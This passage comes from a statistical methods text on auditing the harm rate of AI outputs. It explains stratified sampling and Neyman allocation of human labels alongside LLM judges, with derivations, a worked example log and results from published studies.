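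Language is another candidate for defining strata. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges on the same responses in English and in five machine translations. It measured each judge's agreement with itself across these versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether a response was safe, its alpha was 0.80 on topics such as violence and crime, but 0.46 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

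Some of this difference comes from the measure. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on the second group matched almost 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.29 because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they could identify where verdicts were unstable but not which were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, called most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice, and whether that is an error depends on the auditor's rubric.

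An auditor with several judges might also divide the log by whether the judges agree. The outputs on which they agree still need human labels. Schwinn and colleagues found several harmful requests for which their four judges were almost unanimous about the responses but mostly wrong. When three of the judges were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too.

The labels that define the strata do not have to be accurate, because a stratum is the set of outputs that received a given label. Wrong labels make the strata less useful but do not bias the estimate, so an auditor can use an inexpensive classifier to assign topics. If a classifier gave 10% of the outputs in the example log the wrong topic at random, stratifying by topic label and verdict would give a standard error of 0.432 points, still below the 0.456 from using the verdict alone. Every output needs exactly one topic label,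 so there should be a category for outputs the classifier cannot place.

### Checking the strata before labelling

The auditor cannot calculate residuals before people have labelled anything. Mozer and colleagues therefore compare possible divisions using the judge's scores alone, and prefer the one whose average scores vary most between strata. They exclude any division in which a stratum has fewer than 100 essays or the largest stratum is more than ten times the size of the smallest.

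They tested this method on two collections of essays that people had already scored in full, with 20 to 25 possible ways to divide each collection. They ranked the divisions once by the judge's scores and once by how much the average residual actually differed between strata. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 in one collection and 0.73 in the other.

The method needs changes for harm audits. In the example log, the largest of the four strata is 38 times the size of the smallest, so the limit on the size ratio would exclude the best division in the table, and even the division by verdict alone. An auditor can drop this limit and check instead that every stratum has enough outputs, and will receive enough labels, to estimate its variance.

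Comparing average scores has a more basic weakness when the verdicts are yes or no. Strata based on the verdict have averages of 0 and 1, and dividing them further by topic does not change those averages. The comparison therefore shows no benefit from separating flagged outputs in topic A from those in topic B, although doing so lowers the standard error from 0.456 to 0.418 points. The verdicts alone cannot show that the judge's flags are less reliable on one topic. To identify such a topic, the auditor needs labels from an earlier audit or a reason to expect the difference, such as knowing that many harmless outputs on that topic contain alarming words.

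### How many strata the budget supports

The number of possible strata grows quickly. Four models, five kinds of prompt and two verdicts make 40 strata, which need 80 labels at the minimum of two each. If the auditor first labels a small batch to plan the rest, and wants two labels per stratum in both rounds, the minimum is 160.

Liu and colleagues tested different numbers of strata on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared AI responses to four kinds of task. With 100 labels and proportional allocation, dividing each task group into two score bands reduced the expected squared error by 30% compared with using the task groups alone. Five bands reduced it by 38%, but ten reduced it by only 36%. Ten bands per group made 40 strata, and 30 of them received only the minimum of two labels. Meeting that minimum used labels that would have been more useful in larger strata.

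A single group can support more bands. Liu and colleagues also used 19 systems that answer questions and cite sources, with 1,000 answers and 50 labels per system. Ten bands gave a lower error than five for every system, but always by less than 10%. In both experiments, the first few divisions brought most of the benefit.

Useless strata add little error if each still gets enough labels. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores before forming ten bands, the expected error stayed within 0.2% of the error without bands. They had labels for a quarter of the items in that test, so the result may not hold for a very small budget.

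In the example log, allocating 1,000 labels in proportion to size gives 40 to the flagged part of topic A, 760 to its unflagged part, 20 to the flagged part of topic B and 180 to its unflagged part. With only 100 labels, the allocations would be 4, 76, 2 and 18. The flagged part of topic B would then have the minimum of two labels, so the auditor could not divide it further without taking labels from other strata.

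Large strata can also be divided too finely. Suppose the auditor with 1,000 labels split the unflagged part of topic A into ten equal strata with 76 labels each. If harm were spread evenly among them, each sample would have about an 86% chance of containing no harmful outputs. When that happened, the estimated variance in the stratum would be zero, even though some of its unlabelled outputs were harmful. Dividing the unflagged part further is worthwhile only if it is likely to isolate outputs that are harmful much more often than the rest.

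The auditor should fix the strata before anyone reads any sampled output. Trying many divisions after labelling and keeping the one with the smallest standard error would tend to understate the uncertainty, because that division would look good partly by happening to fit the sample. If the labels show a better boundary, such as a topic on which most flags are wrong, the auditor can use it in the next audit.

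## Dividing the label budget by Neyman's rule

We can make the estimate more precise by moving some of the 1,000 labels from the unflagged outputs in topic A to strata that vary more, but moving too many reduces precision. Neyman's rule gives the division of labels that makes the estimate most precise.

### Deriving the rule

Let $S_h$ be the standard deviation, within stratum $h$, of the quantity that people measure there. After multiplying out the finite-population correction, the variance of the stratified estimate is

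$$V = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_h W_h S_h^2.$$

Only the first sum depends on the numbers of labels $n_h$. The correction therefore changes the standard error but not the best division.

One more label in stratum $h$ lowers the first sum by $W_h^2S_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses this quantity in a method for choosing labels one at a time. Under proportional allocation, the flagged part of topic B has 20 labels and the unflagged part of topic A has 760, and an extra label lowers the variance about 100 times as much in the flagged part of topic B. The reduction shrinks as a stratum receives more labels, so the auditor should keep moving labels until an extra one would lower the variance equally in every stratum.

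Mozer and colleagues derive the rule with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to minimise a quantity under a constraint. The constraint is that the $n_h$ add up to $n$, and the function to minimise is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h} + \mu\left(\sum_h n_h - n\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $n_h$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h^2} + \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h = \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

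Adding these up over all strata shows that $\sqrt{\mu}$ equals $\sum_j W_j S_j / n$. Substituting this gives Neyman's rule:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}.$$

Since $W_h$ is $N_h/N$, each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to $N_h S_h$. This is a minimum because each term in the variance is a constant divided by $n_h$, which curves upwards. Leaving out the finite-population correction, the smallest variance is

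$$V_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_h W_h S_h\right)^2.$$

The rule uses the standard deviation, not the variance. If two strata are the same size and one has four times the variance of the other, the more variable one should get twice as many labels. Allocating labels in proportion to $W_h S_h^2$ by mistake would lose the whole gain, because in any log the estimate would have exactly the same variance as under proportional allocation.

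### The four strata of the example log

A yes-or-no label with a harmful share $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table applies the rule to the example log as if the auditor knew the true shares.

| Stratum | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_h S_h$ | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Topic A, flagged | 0.04 | 0.400 | 0.01600 | 40 | 178 |
| Topic A, unflagged | 0.76 | 0.045 | 0.03395 | 760 | 378 |
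| Topic B, flagged | 0.02 | 0.458 | 0.00917 | 20 | 102 |
| Topic B, unflagged | 0.18 | 0.171 | 0.03071 | 180 | 342 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.08983 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The standard error is 0.08983 / √1000, or 0.284 percentage points, compared with 0.417 under proportional allocation. A proportional audit would need about 2,150 labels to match it.

Unflagged outputs still receive 720 of the 1,000 labels. They are rarely harmful, but they make up 94% of the log, so even a small error in their estimated harm rate matters. The unflagged part of topic B gets nearly twice as many labels as it would under proportional allocation, because the judge misses far more harmful outputs there than in topic A.

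Reviewers would read about 1 in 20 of the flagged outputs in topic B but only 1 in 201 of the unflagged outputs in topic A. About 18% of the sampled outputs would be harmful, four times the rate in the log, so the estimate must weight each stratum by its share of the log.

Giving each stratum 250 labels would produce a standard error of 0.312 points. This equal split requires no guess about the standard deviations. It achieves most of the gain here because the small strata vary the most. In a log with many small strata that vary little, an equal split could do worse than proportional allocation.

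### The gain over proportional allocation

Under proportional allocation $n_h$ is $nW_h$, so the variance is $\sum_h W_h S_h^2/n$. Write $\bar S = \sum_h W_h S_h$ for the average standard deviation. Subtracting the variance under Neyman's rule gives

$$V_{\text{prop}} - V_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_h W_h S_h^2 - \bar S^2\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\left(S_h - \bar S\right)^2.$$

The gain depends on how much the standard deviations differ between strata. If they are all equal, Neyman's rule gives proportional allocation. In the example log, $\bar S$ is 0.090 and the sum on the right is 0.0093. Flagged outputs account for about 71% of that sum, though they make up 6% of the log.

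Dividing the gain by $V_{\min}$ gives the relative benefit:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prop}}}{V_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{\sum_h W_h(S_h-\bar S)^2}{\bar S^2}.$$

This ratio is 2.15 for the example log, where the standard deviations differ by a factor of ten, from 0.045 to 0.458. Neyman's rule saves far fewer labels when the standard deviations are closer together. If half of a log had twice the standard deviation of the other half, the ratio would be 1.11, and the rule would save only 10% of the labels.

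Harm audits therefore suit Neyman's rule well if the judge is informative, because its verdicts then separate a large group of outputs that are nearly all harmless from a small group that mixes harmful and harmless ones. If the judge flagged outputs at random, flagged and unflagged outputs would have the same standard deviation, and separating them would not make the estimate more precise.

### Which standard deviation to use

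The right standard deviation depends on the estimator. Liu and colleagues use the standard deviation of the human labels for the stratified human mean, while Mozer and colleagues use the standard deviation of the residuals for the difference estimator. The two are equal in the four strata above because every output in a stratum has the same judge verdict.

They differ when a stratum contains both flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose the auditor divides the example log only by topic and uses the difference estimator with full correction. The table compares four ways of dividing 1,000 labels.

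| Standard deviation in the rule | Labels in topic A | Labels in topic B | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (proportional allocation) | 800 | 200 | 0.534 points |
| Human labels | 776 | 224 | 0.517 points |
| Judge's verdicts | 744 | 256 | 0.500 points |
| Residuals | 585 | 415 | 0.470 points |

The two topics have similar harm rates, 4.2% and 5.7%, so the human labels vary about equally in both. But the judge's errors vary more in topic B, where the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.11 in topic A. Topic B should therefore get about twice its proportional number of labels.

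If the estimator weights the judge by $\lambda$, the relevant residual is $y_i - \lambda f_i$. With the best weight in each topic, the division becomes 647 and 353 labels, and the standard error falls to 0.389 points. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies the same reasoning to surveys in which an LLM predicts people's answers. It assigns more respondents to questions where more uncertainty remains after PPI++ correction, which may not be the ones where people's answers vary most.

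GLIDE, the software library by Merad and colleagues, instead uses the standard deviation of the judge's labels. They argue that human labelling reduces the variance most where the judge's labels vary most. This choice is convenient because the auditor knows the judge's labels before people label anything. It also works reasonably well in the table above, because in topic B the judge flags a larger share of outputs and makes more mistakes. GLIDE's stratified estimator tunes the weight on the judge in each stratum. With that estimator, GLIDE's division of the label budget would give a standard error of about 0.399 points, close to the best possible 0.389.

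The choice matters even less in GLIDE's *Stratified data* tutorial, which simulates an assistant used in three regions and divides 400 labels proportionally into 100, 150 and 150. With the tutorial's settings, Neyman's rule would assign 74, 154 and 172 labels using the judge's standard deviations, or 82, 136 and 182 using those of the residuals. Either division would lower the variance by less than 3% compared with the proportional one, because the standard deviations are similar across the regions.

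But the judge's labels do not vary within strata defined by its verdict. In the four-stratum example log, GLIDE's formula would become zero divided by zero. If the auditor split only topic A by verdict, the judge's labels would vary only in topic B, so topic B would receive all 1,000 human labels and topic A none. An auditor with verdict strata should calculate the label allocation separately or use GLIDE's proportional option.

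The rule also has a version for single outputs. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains that the ideal chance of selecting an output is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. Suppose a judge gives accurate probabilities of harm, and the estimator uses them as predictions. An output with a 50% probability has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with a 1% probability has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so reviewers should read the first kind about five times as often. GLIDE also offers this sampling and requires every uncertainty score to be above zero, because an output with a score of zero could never enter the sample.

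### Labels with different costs

Some labels take longer or need a more expensive reviewer. If a label in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$ and the total budget is $C$, the constraint becomes $\sum_h c_h n_h = C$. The derivative condition is then $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2 = \mu c_h$, which gives

$$n_h = C\,\frac{W_h S_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_j W_j S_j\sqrt{c_j}}.$$

Making a stratum's labels four times as expensive therefore halves its number of labels relative to the other strata. Suppose labels cost $1 in topic A and $4 in topic B, which needs a specialist. The earlier division of 178, 378, 102 and 342 labels would cost $2,332. For the same money, the cost-adjusted rule gives about 288, 611, 82 and 276 labels, or 1,257 in all. The standard error falls from 0.284 to 0.269 points.

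That is a small improvement for a fourfold difference in cost, so modest differences in reading time are rarely worth modelling. $c_h$ is the cost of one more label. It excludes fixed expenses such as training a specialist, which reduce the money left for labels.

### When the guesses are wrong

The auditor does not know the standard deviations before the audit and has to estimate them from scores, earlier audits or a pilot. Only their relative sizes affect the division, so if every estimate is twice the true value, each stratum still gets the same number of labels.

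Suppose the auditor expects 0.25% of unflagged outputs in topic B to be harmful, but the true share is 3%. The guessed standard deviation is then 0.050 instead of 0.171. The rule assigns 235, 498, 135 and 132 labels to the four strata, and the standard error is 0.334 points. This is worse than the 0.284 from a correct guess but better than the 0.417 from proportional allocation. Proportional allocation would be the better choice only if the guess were below about 0.06%, a fiftieth of the true share. Guessing too high increases the standard error less here. An auditor who planned for 30%, ten times the true share, would get 0.316 points.

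The size of the loss follows from the variance formula. If $n_h^*$ is the best number of labels for stratum $h$ and the auditor uses $n_h$, then, without the finite-population correction,

$$\frac{V}{V_{\min}} - 1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{(n_h - n_h^*)^2}{n_h}.$$

Because the differences are squared, small mistakes in the allocation raise the variance only slightly. If every stratum's number of labels is within 20% of the best one, the variance rises by at most 5%. But each squared difference is divided by the number of labels the stratum actually gets, so the increase becomes large when a stratum gets far too few. In the example with the 0.25% guess, the unflagged part of topic B accounts for 87% of the extra variance.

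Liu and colleagues found a stratum with this problem in data on whether AI answers were supported by the sources they cited. In the highest score band for one system, the judge's scores were almost all close to 1, which implied that the human labels would hardly vary. But people found only 77% of the answers supported, and the labels had a standard deviation of 0.42. Planning from the scores cut the band's labels from 25 to 5. With 100 answers in the band, this multiplied the band's contribution to the variance by about six.

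A guess of zero is worse, because it can bias the estimate. An auditor might make this guess after a pilot of 20 labels finds no harmful outputs in the unflagged part of topic B, which would happen about 54% of the time. Neyman's rule would then give that stratum no labels and the others 271, 574 and 155. If the auditor counted the unsampled stratum as harmless, the average estimate would be 3.95% instead of 4.49%. The calculated standard error would be only 0.187 points, so the result would look more precise than that of a correctly planned audit.

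One safeguard is to compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of business surveys, examines weighted averages of the two. It proves that small departures from the best mix make little difference, and describes equal weighting as the usual choice. The table shows the effect of equal weighting in the example log.

| Planned harm rate in topic B, unflagged | Neyman allocation | Halfway to proportional |
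|---|---:|---:|
| 3% (correct) | 0.284 points | 0.306 points |
| 0.25% | 0.334 points | 0.329 points |
| 0% | biased | 0.385 points |

If the guessed standard deviation is correct, the halfway division keeps about 86% of the reduction in variance. If the guess is zero, the estimate is still unbiased and more precise than under proportional allocation. An auditor with little evidence about the standard deviations loses little precision by choosing the halfway division.

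### Minimums, caps and whole numbers

A minimum number of labels per stratum also guards against bad guesses. Two labels are enough to calculate a variance but far too few to estimate it well. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum for intervals based on the normal distribution. In the example log, a minimum of 100 would change nothing if the guesses were correct, because every stratum already receives at least 102. If the auditor had guessed zero for the unflagged part of topic B, a minimum of either 50 or 100 would keep the estimate unbiased. The standard error would be about 0.365 points with a minimum of 100, but 0.475 with a minimum of 50, worse than under proportional allocation.

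Applying a minimum can take several rounds. With 300 labels, Neyman's rule gives the four strata about 53, 113, 31 and 103. If the minimum is 50, the auditor raises the flagged part of topic B from 31 to 50 and uses the rule to divide the other 250 labels among the remaining three strata. The flagged part of topic A then gets 49.6, so the auditor raises it to 50 too. The two unflagged strata share the last 200 labels, which makes the final allocation 50, 105, 50 and 95. The minimum raises the standard error slightly, from 0.519 to 0.526 points.

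The rule can also give a stratum more labels than it has outputs. Suppose a log has the same make-up as the example but only 10,000 outputs, and the auditor has a budget of 2,500 labels. The rule gives about 445 labels to the flagged part of topic A, which has 400 outputs, and 255 to the flagged part of topic B, which has 200. The auditor should label all 600 flagged outputs and divide the remaining 1,900 labels between the unflagged strata, giving 998 to topic A and 902 to topic B.

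If the second division had given another stratum more labels than it had items, the auditor would have capped that stratum too and divided again. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that this recursive procedure gives the smallest possible variance. GLIDE caps each stratum at its size but does not redistribute the excess, so the total may fall below the budget. With the standard deviations used here, this approach would leave about 100 of the 2,500 labels unused.

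Raising one stratum to its minimum leaves fewer labels for the others, so a stratum that had been capped may no longer need its cap. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2023) show in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* that extending the capping procedure to both limits can give the wrong answer. Their algorithm applies the caps, sets to its minimum any stratum whose allocation is at or below that minimum, and then works out again from scratch which of the other strata need capping. Their R package, stratallo, implements it.

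The rule rarely gives whole numbers. For the example log it gives 178.12, 378.00, 102.03 and 341.84. GLIDE uses *largest-remainder rounding*, which rounds every number down and then gives the leftover labels to the strata with the largest fractional parts. Here the one leftover label goes to the unflagged part of topic B.

Wright (2017) points out in *Exact optimal sample allocation* that rounding does not always give the best whole numbers. An exact method gives every stratum its minimum number of labels, then assigns the rest one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (2014) connects the problem to the method for dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. For the example log, the exact method gives the same 178, 378, 102 and 342 labels as rounding. Wesołowski and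 colleagues consider the difference in variance generally negligible, so an auditor can use whichever method is easier.

### Choosing the total number of labels

An auditor may start with a target precision instead of a fixed number of labels. Setting the variance formula, including the finite-population correction, equal to a target variance $v$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(\sum_h W_h S_h\right)^2}{v + \frac{1}{N}\sum_h W_h S_h^2}.$$

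For a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, or a 95% margin of roughly ±0.5 points, $v$ is 0.0025². The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for three targets in the example log. The simple random sample column uses human labels alone, and the other two columns use the four strata.

| Target standard error | Simple random sample | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
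| 0.5 points | 1,690 | 690 | 320 |
| 0.25 points | 6,420 | 2,700 | 1,260 |
| 0.1 points | 30,020 | 14,790 | 6,880 |

Under all three methods, halving the standard error takes slightly less than four times as many labels when the sample is a substantial part of the log. If the formula gives a stratum more labels than it has outputs, the auditor has to cap its labels at the number of outputs and recalculate the total. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016) includes a method for finding the smallest whole-number sample that meets a precision target.

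Kim calculates the total number of human ratings needed from how well the judge predicts them. In one example, an LLM has rated two groups of 500 items. Its squared correlation with human ratings, $R^2$, is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and the auditor wants the precision that 200 human ratings would give. The smallest design uses 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. This split follows Neyman's rule, because the residual standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

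Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195 ratings to reach the same precision, 150 in the first group and 45 in the second. That design gives most of its ratings to the group where the LLM is reliable. An equal split is a fairer comparison, and by Kim's formula it would need about 101 ratings, only seven more than the best design. Across the cases Kim calculated, varying the sampling rate by group saved at most 12.9% of human ratings. The savings are smaller than in the example log because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group, so only the judge's reliability can make one group need more labels than another.

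Choosing the total number of labels requires better guesses than dividing it, because the division depends only on the relative sizes of the standard deviations, while the total depends on their actual values. Suppose the auditor again plans for 0.25% harm among unflagged outputs in topic B and wants a standard error of 0.25 points. The formula gives about 730 labels, but because the true share is 3%, the standard error would be about 0.39 points. Planning for 5% would require about 1,500 labels, about 240 more than necessary, and give a standard error of 0.23 points. When a precision target is firm, it is safer to plan for the highest plausible harm rate among unflagged outputs.

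## What comparisons on labelled data show about the gain

Researchers can test a sampling plan on data that people have already labelled in full. They reveal only the labels in a small random sample and compare the resulting estimate with the known answer. In such tests, strata based on the judge's scores usually make estimates more precise. The further gain from Neyman's rule varies much more. In some datasets it adds almost nothing to proportional allocation, and in others it could remove more than half of the remaining variance.

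### Essays graded by ChatGPT

Mozer and colleagues began with simulated trials. Each had 1,000 documents, half from a treatment group and half from a control group, divided into four strata. They varied five things:

- how the judge's average error differed between strata (five patterns)
- how the spread of its errors differed between strata (three patterns)
- how well the judge predicted human scores (two levels)
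- the sizes of the strata (three arrangements)
- the share of documents that people scored (nine levels, from 10% to 90%)

The comparison covered 810 scenarios, each run 1,000 times. Stratifying reduced the variance of the estimate when the judge's average error differed between strata. Neyman's rule reduced it further when the spread of the errors differed, especially when people scored few documents and the judge was weak. When neither the average nor the spread differed, stratifying did almost no harm.

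In one pattern of unequal spread, the residual variances in the four strata were in the proportions 0.25, 1.5, 2.75 and 4, and in the most extreme pattern they were 0.1, 1, 1 and 10. If the strata are equal in size, the gain formula from the previous section shows that Neyman's rule would save about 15% of the labels in the first pattern and 38% in the second. The residual variances for real essays differed less between strata than in either pattern.

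For the real essays, Mozer and colleagues used the two fully scored collections mentioned earlier, with ChatGPT as the judge. MORE, a randomised trial of literacy lessons for young children, provided 5,294 essays, which they used to estimate how much the lessons improved writing. PERSUADE provided 25,996 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, which they used to estimate the average score. ChatGPT's scores correlated with human scores at 0.61 in MORE and 0.67 in PERSUADE.

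In MORE, the strata were four bands of ChatGPT's scores within each trial group. In PERSUADE, they were four score bands, each divided into shorter and longer essays. The table shows the variance of each method when people scored 30% of the essays, relative to the variance when they scored all of them. Neyman's rule used the true spread of the residuals, which researchers would not know in a real project.

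| Method | MORE | PERSUADE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human scores alone, simple random sample | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| Difference estimator, simple random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Difference estimator, proportional allocation | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Difference estimator, Neyman allocation | 2.35 | 1.88 |

The baseline of 1.00 is the uncertainty that remains after people have scored every essay. The harm rate of a fixed log has no such uncertainty, so an auditor should subtract 1 from each figure. For PERSUADE, proportional allocation then cuts the sampling variance by 40%, from 1.55 to 0.93. Neyman's rule lowers it only slightly further, to 0.88.

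This pattern comes from how the residuals vary between and within strata. ChatGPT's scores for the PERSUADE essays were about 1.5 points too high on average, but the excess ranged from 0.55 points in one stratum to 3.38 in another. These differences account for about 39% of the variance of the residuals, and stratifying removes that part. The standard deviations within strata differed much less, ranging from 0.51 to 0.80, and the most variable stratum contained only 2% of the essays.

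With those sizes and spreads, the gain formula gives a variance under proportional allocation that is 1.014 times the variance under Neyman allocation, so Neyman's rule would save about 1.4% of the labels. The ratio for MORE is below 1.003. The table shows slightly larger gains, but each figure comes from a single sample, and chance probably explains most of the difference. Mozer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 samples from each collection and again found only modest gains from Neyman's rule.

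They therefore recommend proportional allocation as the default. It needs no pilot and, in their experience, performs nearly as well as Neyman allocation unless the judge's errors vary far more in some strata than in others. The errors may well differ that much between strata in harm audits.

### AI outputs with common outcomes

Merad and colleagues tested their software on the 568 R-Judge conversations. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstated the share of risky conversations by about 13 percentage points. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time revealing 100 expert labels and hiding the rest.

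The test compared human labels alone with three ways of using the judge. The first was PPI++ with a simple random sample. The second was PPI++ with Neyman allocation across five strata based on the type of application, such as finance or programming. The third was *active sampling*, which selects a conversation more often when the judge's reported confidence in its verdict is low.

All three narrowed the 90% confidence interval by 16% to 20%, and the stratified version did best. The 100 labels gave the same precision as 143 to 157 labels would without a judge. Most of this gain came from using the judge's verdicts. Given a correlation of 0.59 between verdicts and expert labels, PPI++ with a simple random sample should narrow the interval by about 16%. Strata and Neyman allocation together added the equivalent of at most 10% more labels. The test did not include a version with proportional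 allocation, so it cannot show how much of that addition came from Neyman's rule.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, did compare the two allocations. They proved that, in large samples, proportional strata never make PPI++ less precise for estimating an average. They then tested three datasets, with ten strata based on the judge's scores:

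- Seahorse, with 2,727 machine-written summaries that people had checked against the source document
- AttributedQA, with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence and 3,000 that only the judge had scored
- Galaxy, with 16,743 telescope images that people had labelled as showing a spiral galaxy or not

Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ without strata narrowed the interval by up to about 10% on Seahorse, 20% on AttributedQA and 25% on Galaxy. With strata, these maximum reductions rose to about 20%, 30% and 35%. Fisch and colleagues planned the unequal allocation from the judge's confidence because they treated the true spreads as unknown. This allocation narrowed the interval on Galaxy by about ten percentage points more than proportional allocation did, but it added less on Seahorse and AttributedQA. Narrowing the interval by 35% instead of 25% lowers the variance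 by about a quarter.

Fisch and colleagues also report that 300 labels with a judge were about as informative on Seahorse as 600 without one. That would require a 29% narrower interval, which does not quite match the 20% they report. A 20% narrower interval is equivalent to using about 470 labels without a judge.

Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible allocation from the complete human labels to find the most that unequal allocation could achieve. They divided each natural group, such as a type of task, into ten score bands and allocated enough labels for a quarter of the items. They always used the stratified human mean as the estimator, so only the allocation changed.

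| Data | Reduction in expected squared error compared with proportional allocation |
|---|---:|
| AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, preferences between AI responses | 1.0% to 3.3% |
| HelpSteer3, preferences between AI responses | 7.5% and 11.1% |
| AttributedQA, 19 question-answering systems | 7.8% to 69.3% |

The two HelpSteer3 figures are for different judges. All of these figures are upper limits, because an auditor who has to estimate the spreads will gain less. In some of the tests, an allocation planned from the judge's scores was worse than proportional allocation.

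The percentages are also higher than they would be in a large log where people label only a tiny share of the items. When people label a quarter of the items, the finite-population correction cuts the variance under proportional allocation by a quarter but does not change how much variance the better allocation removes. With the same spreads, the percentage reductions in the large log would be about three quarters as large.

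The large gains on AttributedQA are the most relevant to harm audits. For one system, people gave every answer within each of the five lowest score bands the same label. Proportional allocation would put half of the labels in those bands, where extra labels would not make the estimate more precise. When the judge is good, the unflagged part of a log is similar, although it usually contains a few harmful outputs.

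### Correcting the estimate after stratifying

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a correction based on the judge's scores helps once those scores define the strata. They first compared ten score bands with none. In the eight preference tests, leaving out the bands raised the expected squared error by 7% to 62%.

They then kept the bands and applied the best fixed linear correction in each, which reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. This reduction is also an upper limit, because they chose the weights using all the human labels. When they estimated one weight per group from the sample and kept it from taking extreme values, the result ranged from 2.5% better than no correction to 0.5% worse. Estimating a separate weight in every band made the preference estimates 3% to 9% worse, because each band had too few labels to estimate its weight well.

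The relation between scores and human labels might be curved, so they also tried three methods that *recalibrate* the scores, which means learning from the sample what human label to expect at each score. Two of them can fit curves.

| Score bands per group | Change in expected squared error after recalibrating |
|---|---:|
| One (no division by score) | 4% to 38% lower |
| Five | 2% lower to 3% higher |
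| Ten | 1% lower to 3% higher |

Recalibration worked well without score bands but added almost nothing once there were five or ten. Stratification and recalibration therefore use much of the same information. If the log is already finely divided by score, the stratified human mean is nearly as precise as a recalibrated estimate and much simpler. Recalibration is more useful when the labels come from an earlier simple random sample, because the auditor can no longer stratify before sampling.

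### Why rare harm leaves more room for Neyman's rule

In both the essay and preference datasets, human labels or the judge's errors vary considerably in nearly every stratum, so no large group of items can safely lose most of its labels. A log in which harm is rare can have a large group that can.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that an auditor divides a log by verdict and that every unflagged output is harmless. Only the flagged outputs vary. If they make up a share $W_f$ of the log and have a standard deviation $S_f$, then

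$$\frac{V_{\text{prop}}}{V_{\min}} = \frac{W_f S_f^2}{(W_f S_f)^2} = \frac{1}{W_f}.$$

The ratio would be about 17 with 6% of outputs flagged, as in the example log, but only 1.5 with 65.5% flagged, as on R-Judge. Real judges miss some harmful outputs, so the actual ratios are lower. The next table compares real datasets with the example log, without the finite-population correction.

| Data | Strata | Standard deviations | Labels needed under proportional allocation to match 100 under Neyman's rule |
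|---|---|---:|---:|
| PERSUADE essays | Score and length | 0.51 to 0.80 | 101 |
| R-Judge conversations | Verdict | 0.32 and 0.44 | 102 |
| GPT-5 grades of AI responses | Verdict | 0.13 and 0.42 | 124 |
| Example log | Verdict | 0.09 and 0.48 | 174 |
| Example log | Topic and verdict | 0.04 to 0.46 | 215 |

The R-Judge row follows from the shares of conversations that the judge and the experts each called risky, and from the correlation between their labels. These imply that about 74% of flagged conversations and 12% of unflagged ones were risky. The two groups have similar spreads even though the judge's verdicts are informative. Neyman's rule would therefore have helped little even if the conversations had been stratified by verdict, a better choice than application type.

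The third row, which uses the error counts of Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 grader, comes closest to a harm audit because the outputs were AI responses and harm was rare. Neyman's rule would save about 19% of the labels there, far more than for the essays but well below the 43% for the example log when both are divided by verdict alone.

The difference arises mainly because the grader missed about half of the harmful cases, which left 1.6% of its unflagged cases harmful, compared with 0.7% in the example log. Labels therefore vary more within the large unflagged stratum, and Neyman's rule can move fewer of the audits out of it. The rule saves the most when harm is rare and the judge catches most of it.

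### Tests with rare outcomes

The best test of stratified sampling with a rare outcome uses comments written by people. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) studied how online platforms could report the accuracy of their automated moderation, as this EU law requires. They argue that platforms should report recall, the share of violating content that the system catches. Calculating recall requires an estimate of how much violating content the system missed.

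One comparison used CivilComments, a public set of about 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human annotators labelled 5.9% of them toxic. A filter built from ten keywords stood in for a moderation system. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic, but caught only about 33% of all the toxic comments. Of the comments that passed the filter, which correspond to the unflagged outputs in an audit, 4.1% were toxic.

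The task was to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence. A simple random sample would need about 2,250 labels. For the stratified designs, Wei and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to score the comments for toxicity, and grouped them by score. They compared three ways to allocate the labels among the groups: equally, by Neyman's rule with the true spread within each group, and by Neyman's rule with spreads estimated from a pilot.

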